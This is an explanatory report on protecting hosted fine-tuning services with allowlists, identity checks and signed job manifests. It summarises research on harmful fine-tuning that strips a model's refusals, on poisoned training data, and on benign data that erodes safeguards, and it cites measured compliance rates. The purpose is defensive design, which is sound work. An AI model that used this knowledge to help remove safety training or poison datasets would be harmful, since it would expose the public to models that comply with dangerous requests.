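# Signed submissions and provenance review for fine-tuning jobs

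## What a fine-tuning job is and how it can be abused

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of a particular task. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot to answer in a fixed format, sort support tickets or handle specialist vocabulary. A better prompt can do some of this, but it doesn't change the model itself. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) gives this difference as the main reason to fine-tune.

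Makers of commercial models usually keep the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on their own servers, so customers send their examples to a provider, the organization that runs the fine-tuning service and hosts the resulting model. Each such request is a fine-tuning job. It consists of a base model to start from, a dataset, settings and a submitter, who may be a person, an organization or an automated account.

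A fine-tuning service can teach a model a house style, but it can also teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Providers therefore have to decide whose jobs to run, how to tell that a job is the one its submitter approved, and which jobs to inspect before anyone uses the result. One approach, borrowed from software distribution, is to combine signed submissions with provenance review. The submitter signs the job cryptographically, and the provider records where its inputs came from and looks more closely at jobs that are unsigned or unusual. No public fine-tuning service appears to require customers to sign their jobs, so signed submission is still a proposed design, although identity checks and content checks are already in use.

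### One job, from upload to hosted model

Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort incoming claims. Following OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, it prepares a file with one example per line, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50. A dataset that changes how a model behaves can be short enough for one person to read in a few minutes, though many are far longer. Once the insurer uploads the file, the provider has the full dataset.

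Next the insurer creates the job by naming a base model, the uploaded file and a training method. The base model can be one of OpenAI's own or the product of an earlier fine-tuning job, in which case the new job inherits whatever changes the earlier one made. OpenAI's technical reference *Jobs* lists 19 fields in the job record, including the organization that owns the job, the file's identifier, the base model, the method and its settings, the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) and a status that runs from file validation to success or failure. The record identifies the organization but not the individual who sent the job. It also has no field for a signature or a digest of the data, though customers can attach up to 16 labels of their own. OpenAI may well log more internally.

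Providers check content before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an undated page about GPT-4o-generation models, describes a service that scans the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and fails the job if it finds any above a set severity. OpenAI also blocks files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes the error message and insists that the data was clean and that OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of it. The post gives only the customer's account, but false alarms are a drawback of any such filter.

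While training runs, the provider can track how closely the model's answers match the examples. This shows whether the model is learning the data, but not whether the data should be used for training. OpenAI also saves a usable copy of the model after each full pass through the dataset and keeps the last three.

When training ends, OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and a model that misses any of them cannot be deployed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model for the same purpose. It logs only whether the model is deployable, which protects the customer's privacy but leaves later investigators with little evidence. A model that passes gets an identifier, and the insurer can call it like any other model. From then on, the provider can see the prompts and answers.

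All this describes *supervised* fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the right answers and training makes similar answers more likely. In *reinforcement* fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grader (which can be another language model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A supervised dataset contains the behaviour the customer wants, but in a reinforcement job much of that information is in the grader, so a reviewer who reads only the prompts could miss the job's purpose entirely.

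OpenAI's fine-tuning service is well documented, but it is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and since 2 July only those that have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can create jobs. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so what went into them will still matter after the service closes. Other providers still offer fine-tuning, and Microsoft (2026) was still adding training regions and new graders for reinforcement fine-tuning in April.

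### Four ways a job can go wrong

Security researchers usually sort attackers by what they have access to. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can slip samples into training data, those who can edit weights directly, those who publish tampered add-on components for others to download, and those who can only upload data to a hosted service and observe the output. This scheme is sensible for comparing attacks but less useful for choosing controls, because it puts a hostile customer and a thief with a stolen password in the same group, even though different measures stop them.

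**A customer may want the safeguards removed.** In this simplest form of harmful fine-tuning, the account is genuine, the customer pays the bill, and the job does what the customer intends. It can work very well. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which open models refused every unsafe instruction before adversarial training and about 1% afterwards. Screening training examples one at a time misses some harmful datasets, so Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested language models that inspect the whole job instead.

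An outsider can submit a fine-tuning job with stolen credentials. Software usually logs in to a provider with a secret string called an API key, and anyone who copies an honest organization's key can send jobs under its name. Having verified the organization doesn't help the provider here, and may even lead it to review the job less closely. The provider might notice the theft if the job doesn't resemble the organization's earlier ones.

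**An insider who alters a job** works for the customer or the provider and has legitimate access. After a colleague approves a dataset but before training starts, the insider replaces the file, changes the settings or points the job at a different base model. The job still comes from the right organization and account, but it no longer matches what the colleague approved, and the published OpenAI record has no field that would reveal the mismatch.

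**An honest customer's data can do harm.** Another party may have poisoned the data by planting harmful samples in a collection that the customer then uses in good faith. Li and colleagues say the attack literature most commonly assumes that the attacker has access to training data. A model's safeguards can also weaken when nobody has poisoned the data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) covers both cases using two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Training on ordinary maths, sentiment and code datasets made the models comply with more harmful requests, and mixing harmful samples into the data increased compliance further.

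### Safeguards lost by accident

The finding that harmless data can weaken safeguards goes back to Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, then tested them with harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama-2's rate rose from near zero to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, so approving the data without the training settings leaves part of the risk unreviewed.

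These numbers are historical, since OpenAI shuts down GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026. The effect has held up in later experiments, though its size varies widely. Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two small open models and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose in every combination of model and dataset. But one model, trained five times on the same data with only the random seed changed, complied with from 73% to 82% of the requests. If a provider tests a finished model only once against a fixed pass mark, the result therefore depends partly on chance.

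When the same researchers trained a model on its own answers to the training questions, harmfulness rose far less. So the new material in the data seems to cause most of the increase, rather than the mechanics of training.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that the damage benign fine-tuning does to refusals does not come from a few odd examples that a provider could weed out. They chose benign examples at random, for strong conflict with the model's safety training, or for weak conflict, and all the subsets broke refusals to a comparable degree. In their worst case, 100 harmless examples took a model from refusing almost all harmful requests to complying with 85.7% of them. A separate model, trained for a knowledge task, lost only about 10% of its accuracy on science questions after benign fine-tuning, so a customer who checks only whether a model still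 does its job could miss the loss of refusals. The researchers' explanation is that the model still recognizes a harmful request but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal, which fits their finding that a few safety examples can bring the refusals back.

Content filters are little help here because there is no harmful content to find. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same point about benign samples that degrade safety, which can pass through toxicity detectors that remove explicit material.

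Published models look less alarming than the laboratory results. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public models from two small families. Compared with the official instruction-tuned versions, safety scores fell by 4.9 points on average in the Llama family and did not fall on average in the Qwen family. Two of the eight Llama models account for most of the drop, and one of them is the raw model before any instruction training. The other six lost about 1.3 points on average, and one of them was safer than the official version. The sample also includes models that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a similar spread among medical models, with one consistently safer than its base and three less safe.

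Accidental loss is common enough that a provider should expect it, but it varies too much to predict from the dataset. Most of this evidence comes from small open models. It is much less clear how often accidental loss happens to paying customers of large hosted models.

### What a signature can vouch for

An electronic prescription illustrates four terms used in discussing these controls. A doctor prescribes 10 mg of a drug. Software computes a *digest* of the prescription, a short value that changes if anyone alters the 10 to 100. The doctor then uses a key that only she holds to produce a *digital signature* over the digest, which the pharmacy can check without knowing the key. The check fails if the text has changed or if somebody else signed. The pharmacy's list of doctors allowed to prescribe is an *allowlist*. The drug's *provenance* is its history, including which factory made the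 batch and who stored and shipped it.

A job manifest is a file that lists everything defining a fine-tuning job, including the settings, the base model and the digests of the data. A signed submission is a job whose manifest carries a signature that the provider can check against a known signer.

A valid signature shows who approved a job and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the job is harmless, because the approver can sign a harmful job by mistake.

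That limit explains much of the pattern below. The entries follow from how each control works, not from measured success rates.

| Control | Customer wants safeguards removed | Stolen credentials | Insider alters a job | Honest customer, harmful effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check or allowlist (identity checks in use) | Partly: deters some and leaves a name | No: the thief borrows a trusted name | No: the insider has proper access | No |
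| Signed manifest (proposed) | No: the customer signs its own job | Yes, if the thief lacks the signing key | Yes, for changes after signing, unless the insider can sign | No: the customer signs in good faith |
| Provenance record (proposed for customers' jobs) | Little: the customer may supply false entries | Little, though missing records may prompt a review | Partly: helps locate the change | Partly: helps trace poisoned data, not accidental loss |
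| Screening of training data (in use) | Partly | Partly | Partly, if it runs after the change | Partly for poisoned data, little for accidental loss |
| Tests of the finished model (in use) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Often the best chance of catching accidental loss |
| Review of the whole job by an auditing agent (tested in research) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly: subtle accidental loss is hard to judge |

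Signing helps most in the cases in the two middle columns, where somebody other than the approver decided what ran. Even in those cases, its protection depends on where the keys are kept. If the insurer keeps its signing key on the same server as its API key, a thief who breaks into that server gets both and can submit a harmful job with a valid signature.

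## Deciding who may submit: identity checks and allowlists

A provider can check a signature only against a signer it already knows. When the insurer's claims team sends a signed manifest, the provider must already have reason to believe that the key belongs to the insurer and that the team may fine-tune models on its behalf. Some AI companies already check identities, but mostly before giving access to powerful models rather than to fine-tuning. Allowlists for fine-tuning are still largely a proposal, although parts of the idea are in use.

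### What each kind of evidence proves

The easiest evidence to collect is a payment method. A working card shows that somebody will pay the bill and usually supplies a billing name, but the card may be stolen or borrowed. OpenAI also checks a phone number. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like*, customers must enter a one-time code before creating their first API key but not later ones. So the phone check won't stop somebody who has broken into an account from making more keys.

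Account history takes longer to acquire. An organization that has run forty unremarkable jobs is a safer choice than one that signed up this morning, and reviewers can compare its new jobs with its old ones. But if the provider measures history by spending, a customer can build it quickly by spending more. When OpenAI began requiring an ID check for its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, customers in its top two usage tiers could still use the models without one and lost only some features, according to a user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. About $1,000 of spending was enough to reach the highest tier that year. Someone who steals an old account also gets its history.

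Checking a government ID against a selfie ties a living person to the account. The applicant photographs the document and their own face. Software checks that a real person is in front of the camera and compares their face with the portrait on the ID. The company running the check may also compare the ID details with official databases. The check establishes who was in front of the camera at the time, but not whether that person works for the organization or who will use the account later.

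The provider can check an organization instead of a person by comparing the company's legal name, address and registration number with official records. A match shows that the company exists and gives investigators a starting point, but the company may still have no real business. Because many registers are public, an impostor can also copy an honest company's details, so the provider must separately check that the applicant is authorized to act for the company.

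Besides checking evidence about a customer, a provider can impose duties through a contract that names a responsible person. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants confirm that a named person oversees use of the programme and watches for insider threats. They also agree to report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. A dishonest customer can sign and still submit a harmful job, but the contract gives the provider somebody to call, clear grounds for cutting off access and perhaps a claim for damages.

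None of this evidence shows whether an authorized person is acting for someone else. Suppose an engineer at the insurer runs a job for a friend's start-up, using a dataset the friend supplied. The card works, the engineer's ID is genuine, the insurer is a registered company and the engineer has permission to fine-tune. Banks have a similar problem and ask customers who really owns or benefits from an account. A provider could require submitters to state, for each job, whose data it contains and who will use the model. The engineer could lie, but that would be a clear breach, and a reviewer could compare the answer with the data.

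### OpenAI's organization verification

OpenAI introduced its organization check in April 2025 as a way to get access to advanced models. Its current help page, *API Organization Verification*, describes an identity check on a person and a business check on an organization. A product may require either or both.

For the identity check, the applicant needs an original, physical, unexpired government ID with a portrait, a device with a camera and, if OpenAI asks for one, a selfie. OpenAI accepts passports, driver's licences, national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorization cards. It refuses scans, photocopies, digital licences, student cards and company badges. For the business check, the organization gives its legal name, its address and a description of its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI. It may also have to supply a tax or registration number, official documents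 and proof that the applicant is authorized to complete the check. OpenAI may compare this information with business or tax records and screen the organization for compliance and other risks.

An application can fail because the details don't match, the document is damaged or of the wrong type, the selfie doesn't match the portrait, the organization isn't eligible, or a technical error occurs during submission. OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions beyond its notice, and it says that nobody can override a result manually. Applicants can retry or appeal only if their notice or the product offers that option. Refused customers keep the access they already had. Passing doesn't guarantee access, because approval for one product or organization may not carry over to another.

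The limit on reusing an ID has changed. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each ID could verify one organization every 90 days, and forum users described the same rule. OpenAI's current page has no 90-day period and allows each individual to verify only one account or organization. It also warns that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access. Read literally, the current rule is stricter because a person can't verify a second organization after waiting 90 days. This would make it harder for one person to open several accounts under their own name, though an attacker could recruit other people to lend theirs. It would also stop an honest consultant who runs two companies from verifying both.

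Accounts of the process vary. Several users in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* got stuck after a first failure, one of them because of a blurry photo of a licence, and the site kept giving them the same expired link. Persona, the outside company that runs the check, referred one of them back to OpenAI. In *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, another forum user described being rejected after the process had reported success. People rarely start a thread about a check that worked, so these complaints are weak evidence of how often the process fails.

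OpenAI applied the check to fine-tuning in May 2025. Sharma announced in *Fine-tuning updates*, a developer forum post, that verified organizations could now use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini. The post also announced supervised fine-tuning for the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, without mentioning verification or explaining the difference. One forum user replied that handing over a government ID was too risky. An AI safety researcher who went through the process around that time found it quick and easy. Someone on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face, and OpenAI accepted them immediately.

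That is convenient for honest customers, but it might delay a person with a genuine ID and harmful intentions by only a few minutes. The check mainly deters people who don't want their name attached to a job, and it gives OpenAI a lead if something goes wrong later.

### Rules at other fine-tuning services

Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, but it restricts access to GPT-5, a more capable base model. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists both models as generally available but describes access to GPT-5 as invitation-only. Interested customers have to contact their Microsoft account team. Microsoft introduced this restricted release in May 2026. In 2025, it had already required customers to register for GPT-5 and used its own eligibility criteria to decide who got access.

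Account history affects who may submit jobs at both OpenAI and Microsoft, though not mainly for safety reasons. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and accepts jobs only from existing customers. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the same restriction for o4-mini. Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) announces extended training on these two older models for customers who were already using them.

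No service can control who fine-tunes a model with public weights. The AI company Thinking Machines released its Inkling model in July 2026 and made it available for fine-tuning on Tinker, its customization service. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company also put the full weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Someone who fails a fine-tuning service's identity check can download the weights and train the model on their own hardware. Checking submitters still helps the service avoid training and hosting a harmful model itself. The checks are much more effective when only the provider and its partners hold the weights, because outsiders then have no other legitimate way to train the model.

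| Service | Model and method | Who can submit | Main basis for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini, reinforcement | Verified organizations at launch; now existing fine-tuning customers only | ID check at launch, account history now |
| OpenAI | Other models, supervised | Existing fine-tuning customers only | Account history |
| Microsoft | o4-mini, reinforcement | Generally available | Microsoft account |
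| Microsoft | GPT-5, reinforcement | Invited customers | Selection by Microsoft |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Current customers, under the 2026 extension | Account history |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, on Tinker | Tinker customers; anyone else can train the downloaded weights elsewhere | No check can cover training elsewhere |

### People inside a verified organization

Verifying a company doesn't verify each of its employees. An analyst made this point about OpenAI's check in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), and contrasted it with Microsoft's Entra, which connects to the identity systems that large companies already run. A customer can then manage its employees' access to the AI service through their existing work accounts.

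OpenAI also offers customers tools for this, but its default settings are permissive. Its permissions guide lists separate rights for viewing and creating fine-tuning jobs, but the preset roles give both to ordinary project members and even to people with the organization-wide "reader" role. If the insurer keeps the presets, an intern on the claims project can upload a file and start a job under the name of a verified company.

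The insurer can create narrower roles instead. OpenAI advises customers to start with the fewest permissions each person needs and to separate duties, but one of its sample roles lets the same engineer upload files and run fine-tuning jobs. That's reasonable for a small team, but a company worried about insiders would split those permissions between two people. It would also have to check everyone's other roles, because a person with several roles gets the permissions of all of them, so adding a narrow role doesn't remove any they already have.

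Customers can also control which models each project may use. According to OpenAI's *Admin APIs*, an administrator can do this with an allowlist or a denylist, and either can include fine-tuned models. The insurer could keep a newly trained model away from its claims staff until somebody has tested it. This limits the damage a bad job can do inside the insurer, but it doesn't help the provider decide whether to run the job.

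### Special access programmes

The closest working examples of an allowlist are programmes that give selected customers AI models with fewer restrictions. They exist because the same answer can help a vaccine researcher or somebody trying to make a weapon, and the request often doesn't show which of them is asking. OpenAI runs several such programmes, but its published terms for biology and cybersecurity access don't mention fine-tuning, so they are precedents for choosing and managing trusted customers, not for approving training jobs.

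OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before admitting them, OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended uses. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. For GPT-Rosalind, a specialized life-sciences model, OpenAI looks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit and for strong oversight. Approval covers particular workspaces and products. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* notes that API access needs separate approval and isn't included in the plan for academic labs at US universities.

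The cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has the most detailed public rules. OpenAI divides access into two tiers, Blue for everyday defensive work and Red for advanced security assessments, and what each tier unlocks depends on the model. For example, Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its normal safeguards unless the customer has Red. Customers need both Red and a separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialized model. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and buying a large contract doesn't guarantee a place in either tier.

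OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company gets access. An applicant fills in a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides eligibility itself. The approval specifies the users, the models, and the workspace or API organization. An owner at the customer must then turn on access for particular people or projects. Projects that serve the company's own customers don't qualify.

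A provider shouldn't simply extend these approvals to fine-tuning. Daybreak's reduced refusals apply only to approved users and projects, customers must turn them on, and OpenAI can withdraw them. If a security firm trains a model to refuse less, the change persists after the job ends, and anyone who can call the model gets fewer refusals, including people OpenAI never approved.

### What a fine-tuning allowlist could contain

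The design here is a proposal, though several of its parts come from the deployed programmes. Its basic unit should be a particular submitter working on a particular project, rather than a whole company. An entry for the insurer might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Submitters | One named engineer and one automated account, both in the claims project |
| Responsible person | The head of claims data |
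| Evidence on file | Company registration, the responsible person's ID, a signed contract |
| Base models | Two named models, excluding any that earlier jobs have already fine-tuned |
| Training method | Supervised only |
| Purpose | Sorting incoming claims by type and urgency |
| Volume | Up to four jobs a week |
| End date | After 12 months, or earlier if the engineer leaves or the purpose changes |

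#### Entry and scope

A provider should require more evidence from customers as it grants them more rights. A payment method and some account history might be enough for supervised fine-tuning of a small, older model with default settings. For a current model, the provider could ask for an ID check and company registration. It makes sense to require a contract and a named responsible person for reinforcement fine-tuning of the most capable models, or for training on sensitive biology or security data. No experiment shows exactly where to draw these lines. Requiring a contract from every small customer would probably drive many away, but accepting a payment card for everything would make the allowlist nearly pointless.

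Microsoft already sets limits by base model, treating o4-mini and GPT-5 differently. The provider should also decide whether submitters may start from a previously fine-tuned model. If they may, somebody could weaken the model's safeguards in one approved job and add harmful skills in another, and each dataset might look tolerable on its own.

OpenAI based access on training method when it opened reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organizations. Much of the desired behaviour in these jobs is defined in the grader, so a provider whose staff know how to review datasets may want a more experienced reviewer before it lets a customer submit them. An allowlist entry can also specify training settings, since Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates generally did more damage to safeguards.

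A stated purpose is the weakest limit, because the submitter chooses the words. It mainly helps reviewers. If an account approved for sorting insurance claims uploads questions about pathogens, the mismatch is obvious even if no single question breaks a rule. A purpose as vague as "improving our products" would not reveal a mismatch.

An entry on the allowlist allows someone to submit jobs, but it shouldn't by itself exempt those jobs from content checks. Providers may want to let trusted submitters skip some checks to save time, but a harmful job from a trusted account would then face less inspection than one from an unknown account.

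#### Protecting an approved account

An allowlist entry makes an account more valuable to steal. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity checks, which connect a person to an account when they apply, from login checks, which protect the account at each later login. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key. The key holds a secret that an attacker can't copy remotely, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in.

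A physical key works well for a person at a laptop but does little for an automated account that submits jobs overnight with an API key, because nobody is there to touch the device. OpenAI by default requires a list of approved internet addresses from companies using GPT-6 Cyber through the API. The same rule for fine-tuning would block a thief who copies the insurer's API key and tries to use it from an unapproved address, but not one who has broken into the insurer's own server.

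#### Expiry and renewal

People change jobs and contractors finish projects, so an allowlist entry with no end date will eventually give rights to somebody who no longer needs them. A provider should set an expiry date and also act on changes that happen sooner. Customers in the biology programme must report material changes to their application, and Daybreak withdraws an individual's approval if the account no longer meets the security rules. For fine-tuning, the responsible person's departure, a change of company ownership or a new kind of dataset would be sensible reasons to review the entry early.

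Twelve months is a guess at a workable period. Contractors' entries could expire sooner, when their contracts end. At renewal, the provider should confirm that the responsible person still works at the company and compare the past year's jobs with the stated purpose. If the insurer has submitted nothing for most of the year, the provider could let the entry lapse and ask the insurer to reapply when necessary.

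#### Suspension

Access must be quick to suspend, because a single fine-tuning job can cause harm. OpenAI's terms for cyber access define approved credentials as the organization's ID, its API keys and specific user IDs. Customers may not share these with third parties and must report suspected unauthorized use immediately. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund, and if someone misuses a customer's approved credentials, the customer may have to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims. An allowlist for fine-tuning could use similar terms, although uncapped liability might deter legitimate small companies.

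OpenAI warns that changes to a person's role can take up to 30 minutes to reach every part of its system. A provider that checks the allowlist only when a job arrives could therefore start training for someone it has just removed. Checking again just before training and once more before the model goes live would be safer.

The provider must also decide what to do with models that the suspended submitter has already trained, since they may still be serving thousands of people. If the provider suspects stolen credentials, it could pause only the models made since the likely theft. If it suspects that the customer intended harm from the beginning, it has reason to pause them all. Shutting down a model that a hospital or insurer is using has its own risks, so the provider should make that decision separately from the decision to block new jobs.

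#### Appeals

Some refusals and removals will be the provider's mistake. In its Daybreak troubleshooting guide, OpenAI apologizes for a technical fault in its verification process that caused some individual users to lose access. It told them to reapply but did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI also says that its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it.

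This strictness helps because attackers would try to fool support staff who could restore access at will. OpenAI similarly prevents support staff from bypassing its login protections, and a user who recovers an account with a valid recovery key has to wait 48 hours. Still, a customer who has done nothing wrong needs more than another chance to fill in the same form. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a more flexible process for accounts on its chatbot. Applicants get several attempts and can then ask Anthropic to look at the problem. Anthropic can consult the verification records that Persona holds. People who think Anthropic has wrongly banned them can appeal to its safeguards team. Like Daybreak, this process isn't specific to fine-tuning.

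An appeal process for fine-tuning could borrow from both companies. Support staff wouldn't be able to change the allowlist, but a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision could restore an entry after looking at the evidence. The provider would tell the customer the general reason for the decision, such as a mismatched company address or an unexplained dataset, but not the exact rule that triggered it. It could also set a deadline for replying, because a customer with a product to launch may not be able to wait months.

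### When the submitter is a platform

Some submitters act for many other organizations. For example, a company that sells custom chatbots to dental clinics might send every clinic's fine-tuning jobs through its own OpenAI account. OpenAI would see one submitter, although a thousand clinics may be supplying the data. If one clinic uploaded a harmful dataset, blocking the account would also cut off the other 999.

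OpenAI has a partial solution for ordinary use of its models. Its *Safety checks* recommends that platforms attach a safety identifier, a fixed code for each end user, to every request. The platform can create this code by hashing the user's email address. OpenAI can then connect several suspicious requests to the same person without receiving the address. If it is confident that the person has broken its rules, it can block that identifier without blocking the platform's other users.

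The system depends heavily on the platform, because identifiers are optional and OpenAI has to trust the platform to give each person only one. OpenAI warns platforms to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. An identifier carries over between OpenAI's APIs only if the platform sends the same value to each. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so even a user blocked by mistake can't regain access.

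OpenAI documents these identifiers for requests to a model, not for fine-tuning jobs. A platform could put a similar code in one of the job's custom labels, but OpenAI doesn't say it would act on the code. A version of these identifiers for fine-tuning would need to identify both the clinic and the person who uploaded the data, and the provider would have to link both to the finished model. If the provider later found a problem with one clinic's data, it could find every model trained on that data.

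OpenAI's enforcement for ordinary requests also relies partly on repetition. When an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning, and it usually cuts off access if the requests continue for more than seven days. This approach suits a service that handles thousands of requests a day. But a clinic might submit only one fine-tuning job a year, so the provider would have to judge the first job on its own.

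OpenAI avoids most of these difficulties with Daybreak by forbidding customers to share their access with outsiders, and it directs companies with outward-facing products to a separate partner programme. A fine-tuning provider could do the same for its most capable models and require each clinic to open its own account. For less sensitive models, it could approve the platform and require it to verify its clinics, identify the clinic behind each job, and investigate complaints by a deadline. Before renewing the platform's allowlist entry, the provider could pick a few past jobs and ask the platform to show which clinic supplied the data for each.

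## Signing a job so that it cannot be forged or altered

An allowlist entry lets the insurer's engineer submit jobs, but it doesn't show that the engineer approved any particular one. The engineer can show approval by signing a complete description of each job with a key that nobody else has. The provider can then reject a job that a thief sent or a colleague altered.

The idea of signing the inputs to machine learning dates back to at least 2021, when Stokes, England and Kane described a system called VAMP in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They adapted it from a tool for authenticating photos, video and audio. The creator of a dataset writes a manifest containing digests of the data and signs it. Whoever trains a model on the data first checks the signature and the digests. The training software and the finished model also get manifests.

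Stokes and colleagues contrasted comparing digests with using statistical detectors of poisoned data, which miss some attacks and raise false alarms. Comparing digests almost never produces either error, but it only detects changes made after signing. The researchers built VAMP as a web service but reported no measurements of its speed. They also assumed that all the computers running it were secure, an assumption that fails if an insider at the provider tampers with them.

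VAMP protects datasets, programs and models as separate objects. A fine-tuning job also needs a signature that covers them together with the job's settings, because a harmless dataset can do damage with the wrong settings. The design below is a proposal for such a signature.

### Writing the manifest

Suppose the engineer has finished a dataset for sorting claims and the head of claims data has approved it. A small program computes the files' digests and writes the manifest below. The names are invented and the digests shortened.

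```
{
  "provider": "example-provider",
  "base_model": "example-small-2026-03-14",
  "training_file": "sha256:9f2c...41d7",
  "validation_file": "sha256:03be...c86a",
  "method": "supervised",
  "grader": null,
  "settings": {
    "epochs": 3,
    "batch_size": 16,
    "learning_rate_multiplier": 1,
    "seed": 42
  },
  "submitter": "claims-project/engineer-07",
  "purpose": "Sort incoming claims by type and urgency",
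  "start_before": "2026-10-09T17:00:00Z",
  "single_use_number": "b81f6e20c45d9a37"
}
```

The two file fields contain digests instead of file names, because someone can change a file's contents without changing its name. SHA-256, a standard way to compute digests, turns a file of any size into 64 characters.

The base model is harder to identify exactly because the insurer doesn't have the weights, so it can't compute their digest and has to rely on the provider's identifier. It should at least use a dated version. OpenAI has offered models under general names, such as `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which can refer to a different model next month.

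The manifest needs to give actual numbers for the training settings. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* shows that customers can enter "auto" for the batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data (epochs), and that OpenAI generates a random seed if the customer gives none. A signer who leaves "auto" in the manifest approves whatever values the provider's software picks.

This job is supervised, so it has no grader, and the manifest explicitly records the absence of a grader to prevent anyone from adding one later. In a reinforcement job, the grader field would be much longer. OpenAI's graders include simple text comparisons, Python scripts, language models that give scores, and formulas that combine several graders. For a script, the manifest would need the code or its digest and the version of the software environment that runs it. For a language model, it would need the model's identifier,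 instructions and settings.

The last two fields limit reuse. Training must begin before the stated time, and the single-use number is a random value that the insurer never repeats. The provider's name prevents anyone from taking a manifest signed for one company's service and submitting it to another's.

### One fixed form

Software can write the same manifest in many ways, such as by reordering the fields, adding a space or writing 1 as 1.0. Each version has a different digest, so a signature made for one would fail on the others. The submitter and provider therefore need to agree on one fixed form, with rules for order, spacing, numbers and special characters. VAMP uses standardized versions of two common formats, JSON for text and CBOR for binary data. Oracle's *Request Signatures*, which explains how customers sign requests to Oracle's cloud, warns that authentication fails if the parameters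 in a web address change order after signing.

The rules should also forbid repeated fields. If a manifest contained two values for the number of epochs, the checking software might read one and the training software the other, so the provider would run a different job from the one it verified.

Once the manifest is in its fixed form, the engineer's program computes the manifest's digest and signs it with a private key. The provider has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. Some signing schemes don't separate checking from signing. Under the standard scheme in AWS's *Amazon Signature Version 4 for API requests*, Amazon recreates the signature itself and compares it with the one it received. That is fine for confirming who sent a request, but if a fine-tuning provider could recreate its customers' signatures, some of its employees could forge them. Amazon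 also has a version of the scheme in which it stores only public keys, and signed submissions should work that way.

### The provider's checks

The provider could run these checks in order and stop the job at the first failure:

1. Look up the submitter's public key and check the signature against the manifest exactly as it arrived.
2. Confirm that the key is still valid and that the submitter's allowlist entry covers this base model, method and purpose.
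3. Confirm that the manifest names this provider, that its start time hasn't passed and that its single-use number is new. Record the number in the same operation, so that two copies arriving together can't both pass.
4. Compute the digests of the uploaded files and compare them with the manifest.
5. Create the job from the manifest alone, ignoring any settings that came with the request in another form.
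6. Run the usual checks on the content of the data.
7. Just before training, check the key, the allowlist entry and the start time again, and compute fresh digests from the copy of the data that the training machines will read.

The final check is needed because a job may wait in a queue for hours, and an insider at the provider could replace the file during that time. It is easy to neglect because it seems to repeat an earlier check.

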